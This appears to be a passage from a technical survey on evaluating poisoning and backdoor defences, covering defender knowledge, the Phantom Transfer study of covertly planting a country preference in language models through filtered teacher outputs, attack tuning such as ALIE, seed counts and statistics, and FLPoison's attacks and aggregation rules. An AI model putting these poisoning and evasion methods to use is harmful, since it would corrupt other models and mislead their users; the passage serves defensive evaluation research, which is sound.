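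$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

With 50 clients and 10 attackers, the bound is 0.33 if the server assumes 10 attackers and 1.0 if it assumes 20. With no attackers, the same guesses give 0.25 and 0.67. The error of the paper's best rule is within a factor of 84 of the bound, so the bound is a better guide to the trend than to the actual error. Because the error scales with the variance of the honest updates, overestimating the number of attackers should increase the error most when clients' data differ widely.

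The coordinate-wise median needs no estimate of $f$, so a benchmark that supplies the exact value gives the trimmed mean an advantage over it. Rerunning the trimmed mean with estimates of half and twice the true value would show how much its score depends on that information. Centralised filters raise the same issue. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE, a related filter, both assume a known upper bound on the poison ratio.

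A clean reference set is another resource, and its value depends on whether it really is clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), the paper that introduced Meta-Sift, tested several defences with clean and with contaminated reference sets. *SAGE* (2026) reports from those tests that five representative defences collapsed once less than 1% of the set was poisoned. BackdoorBench gives its fine-tuning defences 2,500 clean images, so less than 1% would be fewer than 25 images. A comparison should therefore include a run with a few poisoned examples in the reference set. SAGE itself requires a small set of verified examples labelled as clean or poisoned, so the defender must already have caught some of the poison.

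Some defences are also told the attack's type or target. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) marks which defences the researchers gave "oracular knowledge", a practice worth copying.

### Basic and oracle defenders in Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made the defender's knowledge an explicit part of the experiment. To attack language models, they tell a "teacher" model to love a country, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to ordinary requests. They then remove every answer that visibly refers to the UK. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still tend to name the UK when asked for their favourite country.

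The researchers tested several defences in two versions. A basic defender looks for poisoning without knowing the method or the target, while an oracle defender knows both. One defence uses a language model as a judge to remove suspicious samples. The basic judge first scans 1,000 samples for suspicious themes, while the oracle judge is given a full description of the attack. Another defence flags samples with unusual word frequencies. Its basic version compares them with ordinary public data and sets the threshold to flag 5% of a separate clean dataset, so it can be set up without measuring the attack's success. The oracle version compares the poisoned data with a clean copy made in the same way.

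The study also has a control that removes 10% of the samples at random. Every sample in the main tests was poisoned, so random removal shrinks the dataset without changing the poison ratio. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4.1 named the attacker's target after training on the remaining data.

| Target | Random removal | Basic judge | Oracle judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
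| Catholicism | 64 | 74 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 74 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 31 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 58 | 56 | 44 |

The basic judge did no better than random removal overall, and the oracle judge did only slightly better. Each figure comes from about 50 questions to one trained model, so the sampling error alone is up to seven points. Paraphrasing did better than the control for all four targets, but a strong effect remained in most cases. The judges and word filters caught at most 6% of the poisoned samples, close to their false-alarm rates on clean data.

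These filters did work against some attacks. The basic versions of both caught every sample in a standard backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word, and the oracle judge also caught every sample from two subtler attacks.

An oracle test, which gives the defence the attack's target and method, is most informative when the defence fails. A defence that can't find the poison with this information probably won't find it with less. Success is much weaker evidence, because no real defender has a full description of the attack. Papers that give their own defence oracle knowledge and then report success are therefore relying on the less informative result.

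The random control should remove as many samples as the defence does. Removing 10% is more than enough to match the judges and word filters. But Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real poisoned samples and discarded everything it didn't predict to be clean. Its accuracy was only about 30% across five classes, so it may have discarded far more than 10%. This defence cut the ASR for Stalin to 0% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but only a control that removed the same number of samples could show how much of that drop came from having less data.

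### Attacks need tuning too

A carefully tuned defence will look good against an attack left at its default settings. ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), a model poisoning attack, hides hostile updates within the normal spread of honest ones. An attack factor $\tau$ controls how far the hostile updates are from the honest average. If $\tau$ is too small, the attack does little, and if it is too large, a defence can spot it. ALIE seems to have been under-tuned in FLPoison.

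González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing federated defences, offer ALIE both with a fixed factor and in a version called Opt-ALIE. The optimised version tries a range of values on the current updates and keeps

$$\tau_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_\tau\ \big\|\,\bar{x}_{\text{honest}}-\mathcal{A}(\text{honest updates and attack}_\tau)\,\big\|_2,$$

the value that moves the output of the server's rule $\mathcal{A}$ furthest from the honest average. This requires knowledge of the rule and of the honest updates, so Opt-ALIE is an adaptive attack. For a fixed panel, the equivalent would be to tune $\tau$ once against plain averaging and use the same value against every defence.

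The attack that moves the average furthest in each round may not do the most damage by the end of training. In one ByzFL example, a trimmed mean with extra preprocessing held up well against Opt-ALIE but did badly against two other attacks. Attacks, like defences, therefore need a stated tuning budget and objective. An attacker may look at the ASR while tuning if the threat model allows practice on a similar system.

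ByzFL's score for defences contains a small leak of the kind described above. For each attack, it records the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, then takes the lowest of these across attacks. A model that reaches 80% in round 30 and ends at 10% would be recorded at 80% for that attack, although a server without clean test data wouldn't know to stop at round 30. Scoring the final model, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did even for their oracle, avoids the problem.

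## How many random seeds does a comparison need?

Chance alone can produce a gap between two defences' scores, even when the attacks and hyperparameters are fixed. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several seeds, the numbers that determine a random generator's output, and average the results. The number of seeds they need depends mostly on how much the scores vary, which differs greatly between attacks and defences.

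### What chance decides

| Random choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, batch order and augmentation | Training on the same data can end in a different model |
| The examples to poison | Some examples influence the model more than others |
| The target image or class | Some targets are already close to the attacker's class |
| The trigger's pattern and position | Some triggers are easier to learn |
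| Federated: the split of data among clients | An uneven split makes honest clients look like outliers |
| Federated: the malicious clients | A client can do little by flipping the labels of a class it hardly has |
| Federated: the clients sampled each round | Attackers may be absent from one round and dominate another |

The last of these can matter even when the adversary ratio is modest. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 clients each round, about 10% of rounds will include no malicious clients, and in about 2.5% at least half of the sampled clients will be malicious. A defence that needs an honest majority could fail in those rounds, and a failure near the end of training leaves little time to recover.

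### One global seed or several

The simplest approach is to set one global seed when the program starts. Every random choice then takes the next numbers from the same stream, so each choice affects all the later ones. Suppose defence A adds random noise to the updates and defence B doesn't. A uses up extra numbers in the first round, so from the second round on, the two runs sample different clients and shuffle the data differently, even though they started with the same seed.

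Giving each source of randomness its own generator and seed prevents this. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of backdoors in DNA sequence models, uses one seed for the initial weights and data order and another for the choice and placement of the poison. For Evo 2, one of its two models, the clean and poisoned versions are trained on identical data at every step except where poison replaces a clean sample. An early version of the ByzFL library also had a separate seed for splitting the data among clients, according to its PyPI page.

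Federated simulations often train several clients in parallel. If the clients share a random number generator, the numbers each one receives depend on the order in which they draw, which can vary between runs. *BlazeFL* (2026) describes a simulator that gives every client its own random stream and processes their results in a fixed order. Ten repeats in this simulator gave exactly the same final accuracy, while ten repeats without seed control in Flower, a popular simulator, had a standard deviation of 1.24 percentage points.

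Some studies deliberately use one seed to control all the randomness in a run. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) uses a single seed for the data split, client sampling, initial weights, batch order and any randomness in the attack, and repeats the main experiment with five seeds. This measures the total variation, but it can't show whether a bad run was due to the split or the initial weights.

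Researchers have to change one seed at a time to find out how much each source of randomness affects the results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) did this on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, training 4,000 networks for each combination it compared. After 64 passes through the data, changing any one of the three seeds produced as much variation as changing all three. Fixing only the initial weights therefore does not stabilise the results, because small differences elsewhere grow during training.

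### How much the scores vary

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), is the standard study of this problem outside security. They took five tasks, including image classification and text analysis, and trained each model 200 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources constant. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and changing the data order or repeating the hyperparameter search had about the same effect as changing the weights. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement.

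Much of the variation from redrawing the data came from the limited size of the test set. This matters for rare classes in tabular data. If a model catches 80 of 100 test frauds, the standard error of its recall is about four percentage points, and retraining with new seeds can't remove that error if the test rows stay the same.

Bouthillier and colleagues also showed that repeating only part of the process gives a misleadingly stable average. If the runs share some random choice, their scores are correlated, and the variance of an average over $k$ runs is

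$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs. The second term doesn't disappear as $k$ grows. In their experiments, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were worth, at best, two runs in which everything was redrawn and the hyperparameters tuned afresh. Varying everything except the hyperparameters came much closer to that ideal, at about one-fiftieth of the computing cost.

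The same reasoning applies to a federated benchmark that uses a single data split. Suppose the choice of split contributes a standard deviation of four points and the rest of training contributes three, which combine to give a standard deviation of five. If ten runs on one split are averaged to estimate how the defence does on splits of that kind, the standard error is about 4.1 points. It falls to 1.6 points if each of the ten runs uses a new split.

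The way data is split among clients can greatly affect how much results vary between seeds. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) trained language models without any attack. The standard deviation of the final loss between seeds was roughly ten times as high with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.5$ as with IID data, although the average loss barely changed.

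Poisoning results can vary very little or a great deal between seeds. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), clean accuracy and ASR each varied by less than 0.5 points across five seeds for three image backdoors, including BadNets. The models were undefended, and 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, which is plenty for these attacks.

Results can be much less stable when there is little poison. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning language models, varied the seed that selects the data and found a median standard error of 5.1 points in the ASR. A few settings had standard deviations above 10 points, apparently because the attack depended on which poisoned examples the model was trained on. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that the ASR jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. It used one seed for each amount, which the paper notes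 is too few to distinguish a true threshold from a gradual rise with a lot of variation between runs.

Robust aggregation produces some of the largest variation. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested its own aggregation rule and several others on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from many writers, with 20 clients, six of them malicious. The table shows final accuracy in percent for one training setup, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. In the "Fall of Empires" attack, malicious clients send the average of the honest updates multiplied by a negative number, here a small one. The median, trimmed mean and Krum were all used with a preprocessing step that mixes each update with its nearest neighbours.

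| Server rule | Label flipping | Fall of Empires |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.7 ± 1.0 | 83.8 ± 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.9 ± 0.6 | 70.3 ± 0.4 |
| Median | 84.0 ± 0.2 | 47.5 ± 31.0 |
| Krum | 84.0 ± 0.3 | 47.8 ± 31.1 |
| ProDiGy | 83.7 ± 0.8 | 82.6 ± 0.7 |

The trimmed mean's 23-point lead over the median under the Fall of Empires attack seems to depend on a single run. The median's figures are almost exactly what two runs near 69% and one at 3.8% would give, and models that failed completely elsewhere in the same results also scored 3.8%.

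The paper attributes the large standard deviations mainly to the small number of repeats. More repeats would give a more precise average, but they wouldn't make the defence more reliable. For results like these, the share of runs that collapse is more informative than the mean. If a defence collapses in a third of runs on average, there is a 30% chance that three runs will all succeed. It takes eight runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

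### Calculating the number of runs

When scores vary more evenly, a standard formula gives the number of runs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs, assumed equal for both defences, and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting. With independent runs, each defence needs

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. At 5% significance and 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a difference of 3 points when $\sigma$ is 5 points,

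$$n=\frac{2\times 5^2\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{3^2}\approx 43.6,$$

or 44 runs per defence. With only one run each, the worse defence would come out ahead about a third of the time.

A paired design needs far fewer runs. Each seed fixes one set of conditions, every defence runs under those conditions, and the researchers analyse the differences within each seed. If an unlucky split lowers both defences' accuracy by six points, the difference between them is unaffected. With a correlation $\rho$ between the two defences' scores, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the number of pairs is

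$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For $\rho=0.8$ this gives 8.7, or about 9 pairs. At a correlation of 0.3 it would be 31.

Both formulas use the normal approximation, which slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because researchers have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. The exact calculation with a $t$-test gives 45 runs per defence, or 11 pairs if the runs are paired.

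The required number of runs grows with the square of $\sigma$. At a standard deviation of 15 points, which some federated results exceed, detecting the same 3-point difference would take 393 independent runs per defence. At a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as for the undefended image backdoors, two or three runs would be enough.

Researchers usually estimate $\sigma$ from a small pilot study, but this estimate can be badly wrong. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) studied reinforcement learning, where results are highly variable. In one of their examples, a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs led to a plan for 7 runs when 17 were needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs. They also compared five runs of an algorithm with five more runs of the same algorithm and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031).

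Bouthillier and colleagues instead require $A$ to beat $B$ in at least 75% of paired runs. They calculate that testing this reliably takes 29 runs of each method. If the scores are independent and $\sigma$ is 5 points, a 75% win rate corresponds to a difference of almost 5 points, so the 29 runs are for detecting a larger gap than in the example above.

### Putting every defence in the same conditions

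For data poisoning, pairing means giving every defence the same poisoned dataset, with the same target and trigger. In federated learning, it also means using the same data split, the same malicious clients and the same clients sampled in each round. Model poisoning updates can't be identical across defences, because they depend on the current model, which the defence has already affected, but the attack's rule and random choices can still be the same.

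Pairing probably helps mostly because both defences face the same data, split and attackers. Sharing initial weights matters less, since the defences soon change the model in different ways and their training diverges. The correlation of 0.8 is therefore an assumption to check in a pilot study. It will be much lower if the two defences collapse on different splits.

Researchers commonly use far fewer seeds than this. ByzFL's sample configuration (González et al.) sets three training seeds. *FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2025) proposes a federated defence against label flipping and compares it with five others, averaging over five runs. It splits the data among ten clients using a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.5$ and draws the malicious clients at random. At an adversary ratio of 20%, two of the ten clients are malicious, which gives 45 possible pairs, so five runs can cover at most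 five of them. The paper doesn't specify whether all the defences faced the same pairs.

With five runs per defence and a $\sigma$ of 5 points, the formula gives a detectable difference of almost 9 points if the runs are independent and 4 points if they are paired with a correlation of 0.8. Both figures are too low for such a small sample. Pairing takes almost no extra work, since researchers only need to reuse the same seeds properly, whereas adding runs can take many hours. Xiong and colleagues report an average of about 45 minutes per run for Krum on CIFAR-10, so 44 runs would take 33 hours and nine would take about seven.

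A paired result should come with an interval for the difference. For five seeds, *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026) uses

$$\bar d\pm 2.776\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt5},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference within a seed and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences. If defence $A$ beats $B$ by 5, 1, 4, −1 and 6 points, the average is 3 and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6. Five seeds are too few here to establish which defence is better.

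The final comparison also has to use different seeds from those used for tuning. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) selected some of its methods' settings using seed 42 and included that seed in the final average. The paper acknowledges that this makes the winners look slightly better than they are.

### Why the same seed can give different results

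Even with every seed fixed, training on a graphics processor (GPU) may produce a different model each time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change between runs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists automatic algorithm selection as another cause.

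These tiny differences grow during training. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated runs matched exactly on a CPU, but on a GPU their weights diverged within 100 training steps. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) trained a network 50 times with the same seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy with the same seed was 74% of that with different seeds.

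Any small disturbance can produce nearly the full variation, so changing only the initial weights might also have given 74% or more. The 2020 paper's conclusion that GPU effects are much greater than the other sources of randomness therefore doesn't follow.

Software settings can remove most of this randomness, but they sometimes slow training. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports a small test in which training took 0.48 seconds with a deterministic operation and 0.18 seconds without it. Federated simulations also need to add up the clients' updates in a fixed order. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) does this and fixes the versions of its software packages, after finding that they had changed between runs. It warns that differences below one point are smaller than several such artefacts.

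A fair comparison doesn't require runs to be exactly repeatable, because averaging over seeds also averages out the random variation the GPU introduces. Repeatability is mainly useful for checking someone else's result or finding out why a particular run collapsed.

### Comparing many defences at once

FLPoison's 17 defences allow 136 pairwise comparisons. If all the defences were equally good, testing each pair at 5% significance would still produce about seven false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. In the earlier example, this raises the number of runs needed per defence from 44 to 108 if the runs are independent, or from 9 to 22 if they are paired. Testing against several attacks multiplies the comparisons again. Researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing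 a few comparisons in advance, such as each defence against the undefended baseline.

Ranks need intervals too, because a tiny change in score can move a defence several places. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* measures how visible backdoors are inside a model. Three attacks scored between 1.90 and 2.11 across five seeds, so their order could change from seed to seed. In *PoisonForge*, the main ordering of attack settings was the same for every seed, despite the larger variation, because the gaps between settings were large.

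Bootstrapping can give an interval for each defence's rank. The seeds are resampled with replacement many times, keeping all the defences' results for a seed together, and the defences are ranked each time. The interval is the middle 95% of a defence's ranks. This method is unreliable with few seeds, and Colas and colleagues advise against using a bootstrap test with fewer than 20.

The corrected pairwise tests give a more cautious interval for a defence's rank. If two of the 17 defences are significantly better than defence $A$ and nine are significantly worse, $A$ ranks somewhere between third and eighth. Bouthillier and colleagues consider the choice of a single winner partly arbitrary when there are many contestants, and recommend highlighting every method that doesn't differ significantly from the best.

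## How does FLPoison test federated defences?

FLPoison is open-source code for running poisoning experiments in federated learning, and also the large experiment that Zhang and colleagues published with it in February 2025. Earlier papers had mostly studied model poisoning and data poisoning apart, so it was unclear whether a defence against one would also work against the other. Zhang and colleagues crossed every attack with every defence under the same few training set-ups:

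| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Eight untargeted, seven targeted or backdoor | 15 |
| Defence | 11 designed for model poisoning, six for data poisoning | 17 |
| Dataset and network | MNIST with LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 | 2 |
| Training algorithm | FedSGD, FedOpt | 2 |
| Data split | IID, Dirichlet with $\alpha=0.5$ | 2 |

That makes $15\times17\times2\times2\times2=2{,}040$ settings, not counting runs with plain averaging or runs without an attack. Some of the CIFAR-10 runs ended in errors.

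LeNet-5 is a small network from the 1990s, designed for handwritten characters. Because the dataset and the network change together, a defence that works on MNIST may fail on CIFAR-10 because of the photographs or because of the larger network. Every client holds the same number of images in both data splits, and only the mix of classes differs between clients in the non-IID split.

### Attacks that change the update

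The eight untargeted attacks are all model-poisoning attacks. In the formulas below, $g_i$ is the update that client $i$ would send if it were honest, $\bar g$ is the average of the honest updates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (calculated per parameter) and $\tilde g$ is the update that a hostile client sends. There are $n$ clients, of which $f$ are hostile.

The two simplest attacks need no information about other clients. The Gaussian attack sends random noise, and sign flipping sends the client's own update backwards:

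$$\tilde g_i=-g_i$$

Suppose all clients would send similar updates if they were honest. If four of 20 flip the sign of theirs, the plain average shrinks to $(16-4)/20=60\%$ of its honest value, so training slows but still moves in the right direction. If 24 of 50 do, the average shrinks to 4% and training almost stops.

ALIE, the attack that hides within the normal spread of honest updates, shifts every parameter by a set number of standard deviations:

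$$\tilde g=\bar g-\tau\sigma$$

The original recipe for $\tau$ comes from counting votes. To form a majority, the attacker needs $s=\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor-f$ honest clients whose values lie even further out than the hostile one. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the largest shift that still leaves that many is

$$\tau=\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{n-f-s}{n-f}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the distribution into a number of standard deviations. With four hostile clients out of 20, $s$ is 7 and $\tau$ is only about 0.16. With 24 out of 50, $s$ is 2 and $\tau$ is about 1.43.

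This formula doesn't depend on the data, so it gives the same $\tau$ for digits and photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that ALIE was strong on MNIST but weak on CIFAR-10, and concluded that $\tau$ needs tuning by hand. They still used the formula's value in the benchmark, which is why ALIE looks under-tuned there.

Inner-product manipulation, or IPM, is the attack that appeared above as "Fall of Empires". Hostile clients send a negative multiple of the honest average:

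$$\tilde g=-\epsilon\,\bar g$$

Plain averaging then gives $\frac{(n-f)-\epsilon f}{n}\,\bar g$. This points opposite to $\bar g$ only if $\epsilon$ exceeds $(n-f)/f$, which is 4 for four attackers out of 20 and about 1.08 for 24 out of 50. A smaller $\epsilon$ has little effect on an average, but it can defeat a rule that selects updates with close neighbours, because the hostile updates are identical to one another.

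MinMax comes from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. The attacker picks a harmful direction $p$, for example directly against the honest average, and goes as far in that direction as a distance check would allow:

$$\tilde g=\bar g+\gamma p,\qquad \text{with the largest } \gamma \text{ for which } \max_i\|\tilde g-g_i\|\le\max_{i,j}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

The hostile update is then no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. MinSum, from the same paper, instead limits the sum of squared distances between the hostile update and the honest ones.

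With a single parameter, the MinMax constraint would keep the attacker inside the honest range, but a network with millions of parameters gives the attacker much more room. Suppose honest updates vary independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. A typical honest update is then about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the average, and two of them are about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. By Pythagoras, a hostile update can also be about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the average without being farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. Honest deviations mostly cancel because they point in different directions, while the hostile ones add up because they all point the same way. If the hostile deviation is spread evenly over the parameters, it shifts each by one standard deviation, the same as ALIE with $\tau=1$.

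FangAttack also pushes against the honest direction, and it searches for updates that Krum would accept. This search is slow, and in a timing test on MNIST, a training round with FangAttack took 97 times as long as a normal one. Mimic, the last of the eight attacks, has every hostile client copy one honest client, so that this client's data count for too much. It can do little harm when all clients have similar data.

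FangAttack is an adaptive attack against Krum, but FLPoison runs it unchanged against the other 16 defences. FLPoison therefore mostly tests defences against a fixed set of attacks, so its results may not show how well a defence would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

### Backdoors and other targeted attacks

Three of the remaining seven attacks plant backdoors and differ mainly in what the hostile clients train on. In the federated version of BadNets, all hostile clients use the same patch. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) gives each hostile client one piece of the patch, then uses the whole patch at test time. The edge-case attack mislabels rare but genuine inputs, such as digits in an unusual handwriting style, and needs no patch. Honest clients hardly ever have such inputs, so they rarely correct the error.

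Neurotoxin is an attack that aims to make a backdoor last. Before each round of local training, a hostile client identifies the parameters that change least in normal training and updates only those, so later updates from honest clients take longer to overwrite the backdoor.

The other three attacks are label flipping, model replacement and alternating minimisation. In model replacement, the attacker scales up a backdoored update to offset the averaging, so one malicious client among 20 would multiply its change by about 20. Alternating minimisation alternates between training for the attacker's goal and training to look normal.

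Zhang and colleagues call all seven attacks "data poisoning", although several also manipulate the update. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoors, classifies Neurotoxin and model replacement as model poisoning instead. In FLPoison, a defence's "data poisoning" score covers targeted and backdoor attacks, and its "model poisoning" score covers untargeted ones.

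By default, hostile clients in these attacks poison 20 of the 64 images in each batch, or 31%. Honest clients' data are clean, so the poisoned share of all training images is lower. It is about 6% if four of 20 clients are hostile, and 15% if 24 of 50 are. Comparing the 31% directly with BackdoorBench's ratios of 0.1% to 10% would therefore be misleading.

### Seven defences, step by step

Suppose five clients each send a single number. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a hostile one sends 9. The mean is 2.6, more than twice what any honest client sent.

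The median is the middle value, 1.0. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end, leaving 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.03. In a real model, both rules handle each parameter separately. Both need an honest majority, and Zhang and colleagues list IID data among the rules' assumptions.

Krum compares whole updates. It adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest total. In the example, $f=1$ gives two neighbours, so each 1.0 has a total of 0.01, the 9 has a total of 126.41, and Krum returns 1.0. Krum assumes a bound on the number of attackers and IID data. It needs IID data because it keeps only one client's update, so if that client has mostly pictures of cats, the model learns mostly from cats in that round.

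Norm clipping doesn't try to identify anybody. It shortens every update longer than a threshold $M$ and then takes the average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|/M)}$$

One client can therefore move the average by at most $M/n$. With $M=1$, the example gives 0.98. The method doesn't use the similarity between clients, but someone has to choose $M$, and a high value lets attacks through while a low one slows honest training.

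FLTrust compares each client's update with $g_0$, the server's own update from clean data. The trust score $S_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

A defence that uses clean data doesn't need most clients to be honest, but the clean data must resemble the clients' data. In FLPoison, both come from the same distribution.

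DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, also comes from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. It looks for the direction in which the updates disagree most:

1. Pick a random subset of the parameters, to keep the calculation manageable.
2. Subtract the average update from each update.
3. Find the single direction along which the results vary most.
4. Score each update by how far it lies along that direction.
5. Discard the $\beta f$ updates with the highest scores, where $\beta$ is a chosen multiple, and average the rest.

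DnC assumes that attackers who all push the same way create such a direction themselves. Its last step uses $f$, a bound on the number of attackers, so its results depend on the same information as Krum's. Zhang and colleagues' overview of defences, however, doesn't mark DnC as needing this bound.

FLAME, the last of the seven, defends against backdoors in three stages. First, it clusters the updates by direction and keeps the largest group. Next, it shortens the remaining updates to the median length and averages them. Finally, it adds random noise in proportion to that median length, which is meant to remove any faint backdoor that remains. FLAME assumes an honest majority and is designed for both IID and non-IID data.

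The table shows what each rule returns in the example, and also what it returns if the hostile client sends −9.

| Rule | Hostile client sends 9 | Hostile client sends −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Krum, $f=1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Norm clipping, $M=1$ | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| FLTrust, server's update 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
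| DnC, one update removed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FLAME, before the noise | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Crude attacks like these make most of the rules look equally good. ALIE is more effective against the median. With four attackers out of 20 and $\tau=0.16$, about seven honest values lie below the hostile ones and nine lie above. The hostile values rank eighth to eleventh, so the median is the number the attacker chose. The error in any one parameter is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every parameter and every round.

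The other ten defences are mostly variations on these ideas. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum totals. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. RFA finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Bucketing averages small random groups of clients before applying another rule, which is Krum by default. Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from the previous round's result. CRFL clips the model's parameters and adds noise, so it can certify some predictions against small backdoors.

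SignGuard, Auror and DeepSight group clients by some feature of their updates, such as the share of positive and negative values, and discard suspicious groups. FoolsGold takes nearly the opposite approach to Krum and treats clients as suspicious if their updates are too similar, on the theory that honest clients have varied data while attackers share a goal. That theory makes sense only for non-IID data, whereas Krum was built for IID data, so each defence is tested outside its intended conditions in half of FLPoison's settings.

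### How many clients are hostile

Every client takes part in every round, so attackers are never absent by chance. Under FedOpt, four of the 20 clients are attackers. Under FedSGD, Zhang and colleagues' table of settings appears to give 24 out of 50. They also used 24 as the highest number of attackers in a separate test, alongside 5 and 10. The FedSGD number is worth confirming in the configuration files before repeating those runs, because whether several defences' guarantees apply depends on it.

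| Defence | Condition | 4 of 20 | 24 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | $2f+1<n$ | Holds (9 < 20) | Holds (49 < 50) |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | $2f+2<n$ | Holds (10 < 20) | Fails (50 = 50) |
| Bulyan | $4f+3\le n$ | Holds (19 < 20) | Fails (99 > 50) |
| Bucketing in pairs, with Krum | $2f+2<n/2$ | Fails (10 = 10) | Fails (50 > 25) |

Krum misses its condition by one client, but the consequences can be serious. With 24 attackers out of 50 clients, Krum adds up the distances from each update to its 24 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. If the attackers all send the same vector, as in IPM, 23 of a hostile update's neighbours can be exact copies at distance zero. Its total then depends only on its distance to one honest update, while an honest update's total depends on its distances to 24 others, so Krum may well choose a hostile update.

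Bucketing fails its condition even with four attackers out of 20, because buckets of two are the smallest that have any effect. A poor score in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence against bucketing at lower adversary ratios.

If the trimmed mean is set to expect 24 hostile clients out of 50, it drops the 24 highest and 24 lowest values and averages the middle two, which gives the median. The two rules should then score almost the same. Yet Zhang and colleagues report average accuracies of 73% for the trimmed mean and 92% for the median under untargeted attacks on MNIST, with FedSGD and IID data. If the count of 24 is right, they presumably set the trimmed mean to drop fewer values, which underestimates the number of attackers and is more dangerous than overestimating it.

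Switching the training algorithm from FedSGD to FedOpt changes how clients train, but it also changes the number of clients and lowers the adversary ratio from 48% to 20%. An attack that looks weaker under FedOpt may be weaker only because fewer clients carry it out.

### Training settings

| Setting | FedSGD | FedOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds on MNIST | 500 | 500, with five local epochs each |
| Rounds on CIFAR-10 | 800 | 500, with five local epochs each |
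| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 |
| Optimiser | SGD, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 | Same |

In the paper's pseudocode, a local epoch processes one batch, rather than all the data as the term usually implies. On that reading, FedSGD goes through the CIFAR-10 training set about 51 times ($800\times50\times64/50{,}000$) and FedOpt about 64 times. The two therefore do fairly similar amounts of training and differ mainly in how often the server applies its defence.

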